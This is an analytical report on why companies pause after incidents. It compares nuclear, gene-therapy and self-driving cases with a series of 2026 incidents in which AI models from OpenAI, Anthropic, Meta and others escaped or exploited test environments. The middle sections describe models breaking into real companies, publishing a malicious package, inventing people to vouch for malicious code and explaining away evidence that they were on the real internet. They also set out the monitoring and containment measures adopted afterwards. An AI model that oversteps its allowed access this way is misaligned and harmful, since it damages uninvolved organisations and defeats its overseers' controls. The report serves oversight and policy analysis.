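The nuclear shutdowns show the clearest signs of reassessment, because the plants shared the failed plant's design and their owners fixed specific weaknesses that the accident had exposed. The terms for Oconee are especially strong evidence, because they exempted units whose owner finished the work in time, and a shutdown meant mainly for show would not have done that.

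Fear of an NRC shutdown order better explains the operators' decision to stop in late April. On 25 April the Union of Concerned Scientists had urged the NRC to close all the Babcock and Wilcox plants until investigators understood what happened in Pennsylvania. An agreed schedule with a short list of repairs was much better for the owners than an open-ended closure.

The halted gene therapy trials matched the suspected cause even more closely. However, the FDA chose which trials to stop, so the match is evidence of the regulator's reasoning but doesn't show whether the companies and hospitals would have stopped on their own.

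Boston's request is enough to explain why nuTonomy and Optimus Ride paused. The two companies examined what the city asked to see.

Toyota's pause is the most consistent with signalling, since it was quick, public and inexpensive, and led to no known technical change. But the company's own explanation also fits. A driver who has just seen reports of a fatal crash may be distracted or frightened, and a few days off the road is a sensible response. Toyota would have had this reason to stop even if it was certain that its software was sound. The public record does not contain enough evidence to distinguish between the two explanations.

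Nvidia's motive is even harder to classify. It kept its pause quiet for about a week, which suggests it wasn't mainly seeking public approval, though it may have wanted to reassure Uber or its other customers privately. It also continued testing off public roads, which is consistent with wanting to learn without putting pedestrians at risk, but it never said what it learned.

The evidence for reassessment is strongest where companies had detailed technical information, as in drug trials, or where a regulator supplied it, as with the reactors and the gene therapy trials. The evidence that appearances affect timing is strongest for recalls. There are only two clear examples of companies freely choosing to pause after a fatal accident, Toyota and Nvidia, and neither has disclosed enough to establish its motive. Many developers shared the danger of inattentive test drivers, but this did not lead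 to a wider halt in 2018. If reassessment alone determined who stopped, developers with a single unmonitored driver in each car should have stopped first.

### When motives mix

Firms often need both main motives to justify a pause. In the earlier example, pausing cost Firm B $8 million and gained it $2.5 million in safety and $6 million in goodwill, so neither benefit would have been enough alone. Firm B could truthfully give either reason for pausing, and its managers might disagree about which had mattered more. Spence makes a similar point about job applicants, who can get an education without thinking of it as a signal.

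A pause made largely for show can also uncover a real fault. If 100 firms in Firm B's position stopped work, about five would have the flaw. If engineers at those five spent the four weeks looking for it, with a 60% chance of finding it, they would identify about three dangerous products. If they only waited, all five firms would restart with the flaw. For outsiders who care mainly about safety, what the engineers did during the pause therefore matters more than why the managers stopped work.

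Motive matters more for predicting how a firm will respond to the next incident. A firm that pauses to send a signal will respond to famous accidents, whether or not they are relevant to its own product, and may ignore relevant ones that are obscure. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 was a precise warning to every other owner of a Babcock and Wilcox reactor, but it injured nobody and attracted little attention.

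## How did AI developers respond to each other's security incidents in 2026?

In July 2026, several OpenAI models left a test environment that should have had no internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were searching for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three incidents it had missed. Both companies paused some training that summer, but by then each had evidence of its own incident. No developer without an incident is known to have paused training.

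### How one disclosure led to others

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw models reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening.

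On 23 July Anthropic began a retrospective review, searching its past records for missed incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, all involving tests run by an outside contractor called Irregular. It began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

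In the most serious incident, Claude broke into a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

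OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search every test run. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found incidents in six, or about one in 23,500. Until then, it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A random 10% sample would have missed all six runs about 53% of the time, and a 1% sample about 94% of the time.

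More disclosures followed within a week.

| Incident | How it came to light | Found | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected it, and OpenAI later traced it to its own models | OpenAI made the link on 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude models in Irregular's tests | Anthropic searched its past runs | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Claude and OpenAI models in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers | 28 July | 4 August |
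| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | Irregular told OpenAI | 29 July | 4 August |
| A Meta model in Irregular's tests | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 August |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes running one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, models acted against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

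AISI started that test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, and deliberately gave the models open internet access. It later acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider whether such access was still safe. Anthropic knew by 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems in an earlier test, but it did not say so publicly until 30 July, two days after AISI shut its test down. It is unclear whether Anthropic warned AISI privately. If it did not, AISI ran its test without the most relevant warning available because Anthropic spent a week investigating before it disclosed the attacks.

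Other developers also had to wait for details of the first incident. On 24 July Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called on the company to share "far more details" so that others could learn from it (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI described parts of the incident at a security conference on 5 August and published its full technical report on 26 August, five weeks after its first disclosure. By comparison, self-driving car developers waited two months for a preliminary report on the Uber crash. Anthropic had been able to start without the details because it only needed to know what to look for.

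### One contractor, several kinds of failure

Irregular ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each broke into real systems. Irregular described all three incidents as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their models had internet access despite being told in the test instructions that they had none.

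Accounts differ on why the connection was open. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the machines misconfigured. But a person familiar with the matter said the access was meant to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on how to run them, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

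Irregular's test environment was a shared cause of the incidents, and one developer's search exposed problems at others. Anthropic contacted Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in its tests, as OpenAI (2026) reported. In OpenAI's case too, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. OpenAI therefore probably learned of its second incident because Anthropic had searched for problems after OpenAI's first.

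Irregular declined to tell The Record whether any other clients were affected. It may have told those clients privately, but outsiders could not know which other developers had reason to check.

Neither the Hugging Face break-in nor AISI's incident involved Irregular. Robinson (2026), who runs a publication on cybersecurity and law, warned against treating the disclosures as "one escape repeated four times". The fourth developer in his count was the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose model Kimi K3 fetched the answers to a test from a website that the testers had left accessible. The failures called for different remedies.

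| Incident | What failed | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Models exploited an unknown flaw in a restricted environment | Stronger isolation |
| Irregular's tests | Internet access was on when the models had been told it was off | Checking the connection before each test |
| AISI's test | Testers allowed internet access without saying how models could use it | Limits on where models could connect, and live monitoring |
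| Kimi K3 | The permitted websites included one with the answers | A shorter list of permitted websites |

A developer could have copied OpenAI's main remedy, strengthened its isolation, and still left an internet connection on by mistake. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

Many outsiders were less careful to distinguish between developers and their incidents, which is how developers come to share a reputation. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, told clients that Anthropic's models had "similarly escaped a testing environment", although Anthropic said the models had used a connection somebody left open. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) grouped the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents as "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety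 standoff* referred to incidents "reported by every major AI lab", although Robinson's list a week earlier did not include Google or Elon Musk's company xAI.

There was still some reason to judge the developers together, because several had tested unreleased models with safeguards turned down, trusted the test environment to contain the models, and not watched the tests closely enough. Any company that tested models this way could learn from the incidents, whichever contractor it used.

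### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Neither company stopped developing AI. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Models at this stage often run code and use other software, so a badly sealed environment can let them reach real systems, as can also happen in a cybersecurity test.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
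|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access | From just after the incident; a restricted form resumed "fairly quickly", and OpenAI reviewed the rest case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
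| OpenAI | Work on a coming model, Astra, that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations | From 23 July; internal tests resumed after a brief pause, and outside tests of unreleased models had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some were still on hold on 31 August |

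On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was holding back some work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the top level in its safety framework. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause.

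During this period OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. It also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitors examine a model's actions and its written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something serious, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

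OpenAI calculated that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its detection of that kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. Forlini (2026) also pointed out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that models' written reasoning is an imperfect guide to their goals.

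Anthropic did not disclose its training pause until 31 August. It used the pause to build a safeguard for tests. If a model tries to break out of a test or use an unexpected internet connection, the system blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar system for reinforcement learning, designed to avoid rewarding models for evading it. It also searched transcripts from recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its test environment to reach outside systems. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, and was still fixing them at the end of August.

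In the same post, Anthropic described a longer freeze that was unrelated to the July disclosures. In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for problems such as broken tasks or ways to cheat, and put them back only once they were fixed. Anthropic also began moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work that spring, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* described the move as under way in August. Counting either the freeze or the reassignment as a response to OpenAI's incident would greatly exaggerate how much Anthropic stopped because of it.

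### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had gained internet access through a mistake by Irregular and had exploited a weakness in another company's service. It said this had happened "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The comparison was fair but also convenient for Meta. Investors punish car makers less when their recalls follow a rival's, and an AI developer that discloses after two competitors may benefit similarly.

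Meta said it was investigating, but it is not known to have paused any training. The senator wrote to ask Meta what it had changed, whether its staff had watched the tests live and whether any of its models had gained unauthorised access before.

Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI is known to have announced a pause or published a review like Anthropic's. On 2 September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as only the second leading developer to reveal a training pause. In July, Anthropic had urged other developers to search their records. Some may have done so and found nothing, or found something and not disclosed it. As with the self-driving car companies that carried on in 2018, the lack of an announcement is very little evidence of what these developers checked.

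Comparisons between developers are also misleading, because a company that never searched its past tests has no incidents to report and can look safer than Anthropic, which searched all of its own.

### The case for restarting

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting new security and safety requirements in place. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level but its safeguards were good enough for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out OpenAI's evidence.

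| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cybersecurity requests designed to get around its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems when given very hard tasks, without the usual safeguards | 56% | 0% |

The second test is more relevant to the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI based it on the hardest tasks from the evaluation its models had been trying to solve. A score of zero still leaves some risk. If OpenAI ran the test 100 times, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that makes thousands of attempts at similar tasks would probably misbehave in some of them.

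OpenAI had also trained Astra particularly to respect security restrictions, so a good score shows that the training worked on tests much like the original incident, but is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in unfamiliar situations. Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the requests in the refusal test, which is a clearer gap. OpenAI planned to address some of that gap with monitoring, and to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first.

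The decision to restart the large training run is harder to judge. OpenAI had said it would first gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It described the new requirements in general terms, but did not say what result would have kept the run on hold. In August it had promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but its September announcement gave none of their findings. OpenAI's own staff had set the standard, run most of the published tests and decided that Astra passed.

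The decision may still have been right. OpenAI had changed the environments where the failure occurred, and it kept its largest run on hold after the two-week pause ended, which would make sense if it was waiting for the work to finish. But in 1979 the nuclear regulator published a list of the changes each reactor needed before it could restart, and checked that they had been made. No outside body had a similar list for OpenAI.

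### Who else paid

The costs of the incidents spread beyond the developers involved, although nobody has measured them as carefully as economists measured those of the Volkswagen scandal. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to go public, so neither had a share price that researchers could study.

The two companies bore some of the costs. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Training also uses computing power to update the model, so the increase for a whole training run would be smaller. Experts told Forlini that computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its research, without giving a figure.

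Outside testers now face stricter conditions, including those that had no incident. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- run tests without internet access by default, and check this before each evaluation
- have the model try to break out under supervision before the real test begins
- make sure the task can actually be solved
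- tell the model what it may and may not do, instead of merely telling it that it has no internet access
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes beyond the agreed limits.

The third item addresses a problem common to several cases. Models that cannot solve a task look for other ways to succeed, and in the Hugging Face incident they concentrated on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. But some of these practices make tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so a tester that removes it may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model.

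OpenAI promised its own review of outside testing and said it would recommend security controls to its testing partners. Irregular paused the affected evaluations and began writing guidance. As a result, a small testing firm that has never had an incident may need to buy new monitoring tools to keep its clients. That expense would be an example of incident contagion, although the new precautions may well be worth the cost.

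Customers may also ask more of their AI suppliers. Lowenstein Sandler advised organisations that use AI agents to check whether their contracts require suppliers to tell them about incidents that begin in a contractor's systems. Robinson suggested that buyers ask who tests a model and who would be liable if a test went wrong.

### Pressure from Congress

New laws would affect all large developers, including those that had no incident. On 23 July, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to be able to slow or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. The FRONTIER Act would require risk management, independent audits and incident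 reports.

The incident helped lawmakers argue for ideas they already had. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The FRONTIER Act built on a draft released in June. Similarly, the British government was already preparing some of its drone rules when Gatwick closed.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have required OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The Act's reporting rule covers a short list of serious events, and only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in happened during a structured test.

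Senators from both parties also cited the Hugging Face incident in a 3 August letter, writing that the federal government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge", according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Four days later, writing to Meta, Blunt Rochester called for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure. Such standards would also apply to developers that had always kept their tests sealed.

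### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI developers asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. By 2 September more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed, according to Nolan. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours of its publication.

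"Pacing" became the industry's word for deliberately slowing development so that safeguards keep up. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds: one company putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, and the whole field agreeing on a process that stops competitors from cutting corners. The summer's pauses were all decisions by individual companies, while the letter asked for a field-wide agreement, which no company can provide alone.

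Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses, but it came too late to cause the earliest ones. Nolan reports that the wave of incidents prompted the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun halting work in July, while the incidents were still mounting. The letter may have encouraged both companies to talk about the pauses, and OpenAI used "pacing" in the title of its announcement.

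Supporting a common mechanism also demanded less of developers than pausing. A developer that signs gives up nothing unless the mechanism is created, in which case its competitors will have to slow down too. The signatures may still be sincere, because a company could want to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

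### Reassessment and publicity

Anthropic's review in July looks like a real reassessment of its own risk. The company did not yet know of any incident of its own when it privately searched for the particular failure that OpenAI had disclosed. It acted on the results within a day. The review also led to specific changes in how it runs tests. Few companies in other industries have left such a clear record of what they examined after a rival's incident.

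Anthropic started the review because of OpenAI's incident, but stopped its evaluations only after finding suspicious transcripts of its own. It might have kept testing throughout the review if it had found none, so this was not quite a peer pause. The review is a clear example of a company checking itself after a rival's incident, but there was no clear example that summer of a company stopping work for that reason alone.

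How Anthropic publicised the review fits signalling better. In its July announcement, Anthropic praised OpenAI for disclosing, then listed four ways its own incidents differed, all favourable to Anthropic. It said that it had found the incidents itself, that its models had used an open connection, that its newest model had stopped, and that the failure was closer to an operational one than to a failure of "alignment" (whether a model behaves as its developer intends).

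Anthropic revised the last of these a month later, on 31 August, when it described two alignment problems as well as the security failure. Its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had not hidden this behaviour, since the July announcement mentioned much of it, but the company had first given the public the interpretation that set it furthest apart from OpenAI.

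Anthropic's motive for its training pause is less clear. The company kept the pause quiet at first, so the original aim was probably not to impress the public. According to Axios, Anthropic was still arguing on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a report it had just published. It had probably paused some training environments by then, which is compatible with that argument because a company can pause its riskiest environments and keep training a model in the rest. But after OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, Anthropic looked like the developer that had refused to slow down, which gave it a stronger reason to disclose what it had already done.

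OpenAI had several motives. It had to repair the systems that had failed, regardless of outside opinion. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its own announcements named the incident as one of two reasons for them. The other reason was Astra, and OpenAI's safety framework already required it to act if a model reached the Critical level.

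OpenAI's pause also had several audiences. The company voluntarily told the White House about its plans to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This may have made officials less inclined to intervene. Investors, who were considering its planned share offering, were another audience. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, thought the company was making a legitimate effort, and told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. A pause can therefore also be a signal to a company's own staff, who are harder to fool than the public because they know more about what the company is doing.

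Outsiders could not check either training pause while it lasted. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause without giving the dates, and Anthropic described its own only as lasting "several weeks". Neither company quantified the training it had given up. The pauses would be stronger evidence of caution if they delayed each company's next model by a month, which a less careful competitor might not accept, than if other work filled the time and the release dates barely moved.

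OpenAI announced its pause when its main competitor, Anthropic, appeared to be continuing at full speed, but Anthropic had also held back some training. Keeping the pauses quiet may have made them harder for both companies, since each could have worried less about falling behind if it had known what the other was doing.

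## What have AI developers promised to do if another developer has an incident?

No company policy, joint declaration or law known to be in force in December 2026 requires an AI developer to pause because another developer has had an incident. Only the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring a developer even to check itself. Companies that signed it agreed to reassess their safety frameworks after certain serious incidents, including some that involve models similar to their own. Anthropic did more than its own safety policy required when it searched its past tests in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

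Clauses about other developers either commit a company to tell others about an incident, review its own systems or slow down, or let it relax its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. Promises to tell others are the most common, but the information usually goes to a government. A few companies have said when they would slow down because of a competitor, but a competitor's incident is not one of the conditions.

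### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the original version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment concerned Anthropic's own models, regardless of what happened at other developers.

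Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July, about two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

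An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
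| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these situations is an incident, and a rival's incident could even release Anthropic from a delay. Suppose three competitors have highly capable models and all can show that the risk is contained, while Anthropic's safeguards are worse. Anthropic must hold back until it catches up. If one competitor's model breaks out of a test and attacks a hospital, that competitor can probably no longer show that the risk is contained. The duty to delay applies only when every competitor can show this, so Anthropic would no longer have to wait,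 though it could still choose to.

A developer's response to its own incident could oblige a rival to act. If Anthropic had strong evidence that the automated monitoring OpenAI extended in August was significantly better than its own, and could have copied it at similar cost, the third commitment would have required Anthropic to make a serious effort to match it. Anthropic would then be responding to a successful remedy, perhaps long after the failure that prompted it.

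The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover anything "material to our risk analysis", which could include a competitor's incident. But if Anthropic had published a report the day before the incident, it could wait six months to publish the next. The policy requires faster updates only when Anthropic deploys or develops a riskier model of its own.

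In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its policy that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought that appropriate, according to the policy's public record of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The text in force since July says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. That wording allows a pause after a competitor's incident but commits Anthropic only to considering one.

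Anthropic can change the policy too. It has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic's board must approve changes and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission. An outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. These arrangements make it harder for managers to drop a promise quietly, but they apply only to promises in the policy.

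### Slowing down if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if the other frontier developers verifiably did so. OpenAI answered that governments should decide.

Anthropic's statement is the closest any leading developer is known to have come to promising a peer pause, but other companies' restraint would trigger it, whatever the reason for that restraint. An incident could therefore lead to a wider halt only if the other developers stopped first. The statement also uses "expect", which is weaker than "will", and "verifiably" sets a high bar. OpenAI's training pause that summer involved only one developer, and Anthropic could hardly have verified it because OpenAI disclosed it only afterwards.

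A practical argument for OpenAI's position is that a government could make every company stop at once, so none would lose ground by stopping first. But the position does not commit OpenAI to anything until a government has that power and uses it.

By November, Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the release of its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in general releases, which is narrower than a pause in training.

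Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down, but calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He relies heavily on leading by example. When recruits say that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

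The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that rivals copy some good practices but argues that Anthropic, by staying near the front, also encourages them to race. The summer's events give Amodei's view limited support, because neither Google DeepMind nor xAI is known to have taken up Anthropic's call to search past records.

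In October, Anthropic set a goal of producing a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The goal appears in the company's safety roadmap, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes such goals as "not hard commitments".

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The latest known version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to severe risks in May 2026, when it published a separate document on how it meets new laws. Like Anthropic's original policy, the framework ties safeguards to what the company's own models can do, and OpenAI held back its Astra model in August on that basis.

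Its best-known clause about competitors allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions:

- confirm rigorously that the risks in the outside world have changed
- say publicly that it is making an adjustment
- assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
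- keep its own safeguards more protective.

The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents little harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose a rival releases a model that gives anyone who asks instructions for making a weapon. People who want those instructions will go to the rival, so OpenAI's strict refusals will stop few attackers and will inconvenience legitimate researchers.

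That argument works only if the rival's product is a substitute. It is weaker for a model that attacks other companies' computers during a test, because OpenAI's model could cause further damage even if a rival's model had already caused some. The fourth condition may also offer little protection, because if a rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective than the rival.

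A competitor's incident would not trigger this clause by itself, because the clause refers to a release. But an incident might reveal that a released system lacks safeguards. In that case, the only published response to a competitor's failure would allow OpenAI to loosen its own safety requirements.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said in its February 2025 version that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It also said Google aimed to inform government authorities if one of its own models reached a dangerous capability and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public.

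Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, took account of competitors less directly. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophes if it could not reduce the risk. If a competitor had already released a comparable model, Meta's would be less likely to count as unique, so Meta could assign it a lower risk. Neither Google nor Meta is known to have adopted a clause requiring it to review its systems or stop work after another developer's incident.

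There is a case for not promising to respond to another developer's incident. Incidents differ, and a developer that doesn't share the fault may have no reason to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some work in the summer of 2026 without any such promise. But both companies had written down in advance how a rival's weak safeguards might justify loosening their own. They could have said, just as generally, that they would check for the same weakness after a rival's serious incident.

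### Agreements to share information

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. The forum runs a channel that developers can use to warn one another directly. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models.

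A containment failure like the one at OpenAI could reasonably count as a weakness under the agreement. But the agreement is voluntary, and it is not known to set a deadline for sharing or to require companies to act on warnings they receive. It is also unclear whether any member used the channel in July. Irregular, the testing contractor, and the UK AI Security Institute both badly needed a warning that month, but neither belongs to the forum, so members would have had to warn them separately.

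The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 covers a wider group. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the text as published by the French government, commits the signatories in general terms to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The passage on incidents is more cautious. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's full release of the same text, the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, including "between AI companies". They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

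The text recognises the value of warnings but does not promise that developers will send them. It sets no deadline, does not define a serious incident and does not say who would run the system. Its mention of "material precursor signals of serious harm" is still useful, because a developer could learn from a near miss before anyone was hurt. The warning that OpenAI missed in late May was such a signal.

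Developers that signed also promised to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut models down, including during training and internal use. The text lists pauses as an example of what these mechanisms should allow, but it doesn't specify when a developer should use them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacked teeth.

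Accounts differ on how many countries and companies signed the declaration. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Anadolu also reported that the declaration was open to new signatories, which probably explains the extra countries on the Dutch list but not why the list omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear on both lists. Google, Meta and xAI appear on neither, so even a strict duty to share would not have covered these three important developers.

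### The White House Accord

Six AI developers and suppliers, including the companies missing from the Paris Call, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Later reports name xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI.

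The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It originally had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
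|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

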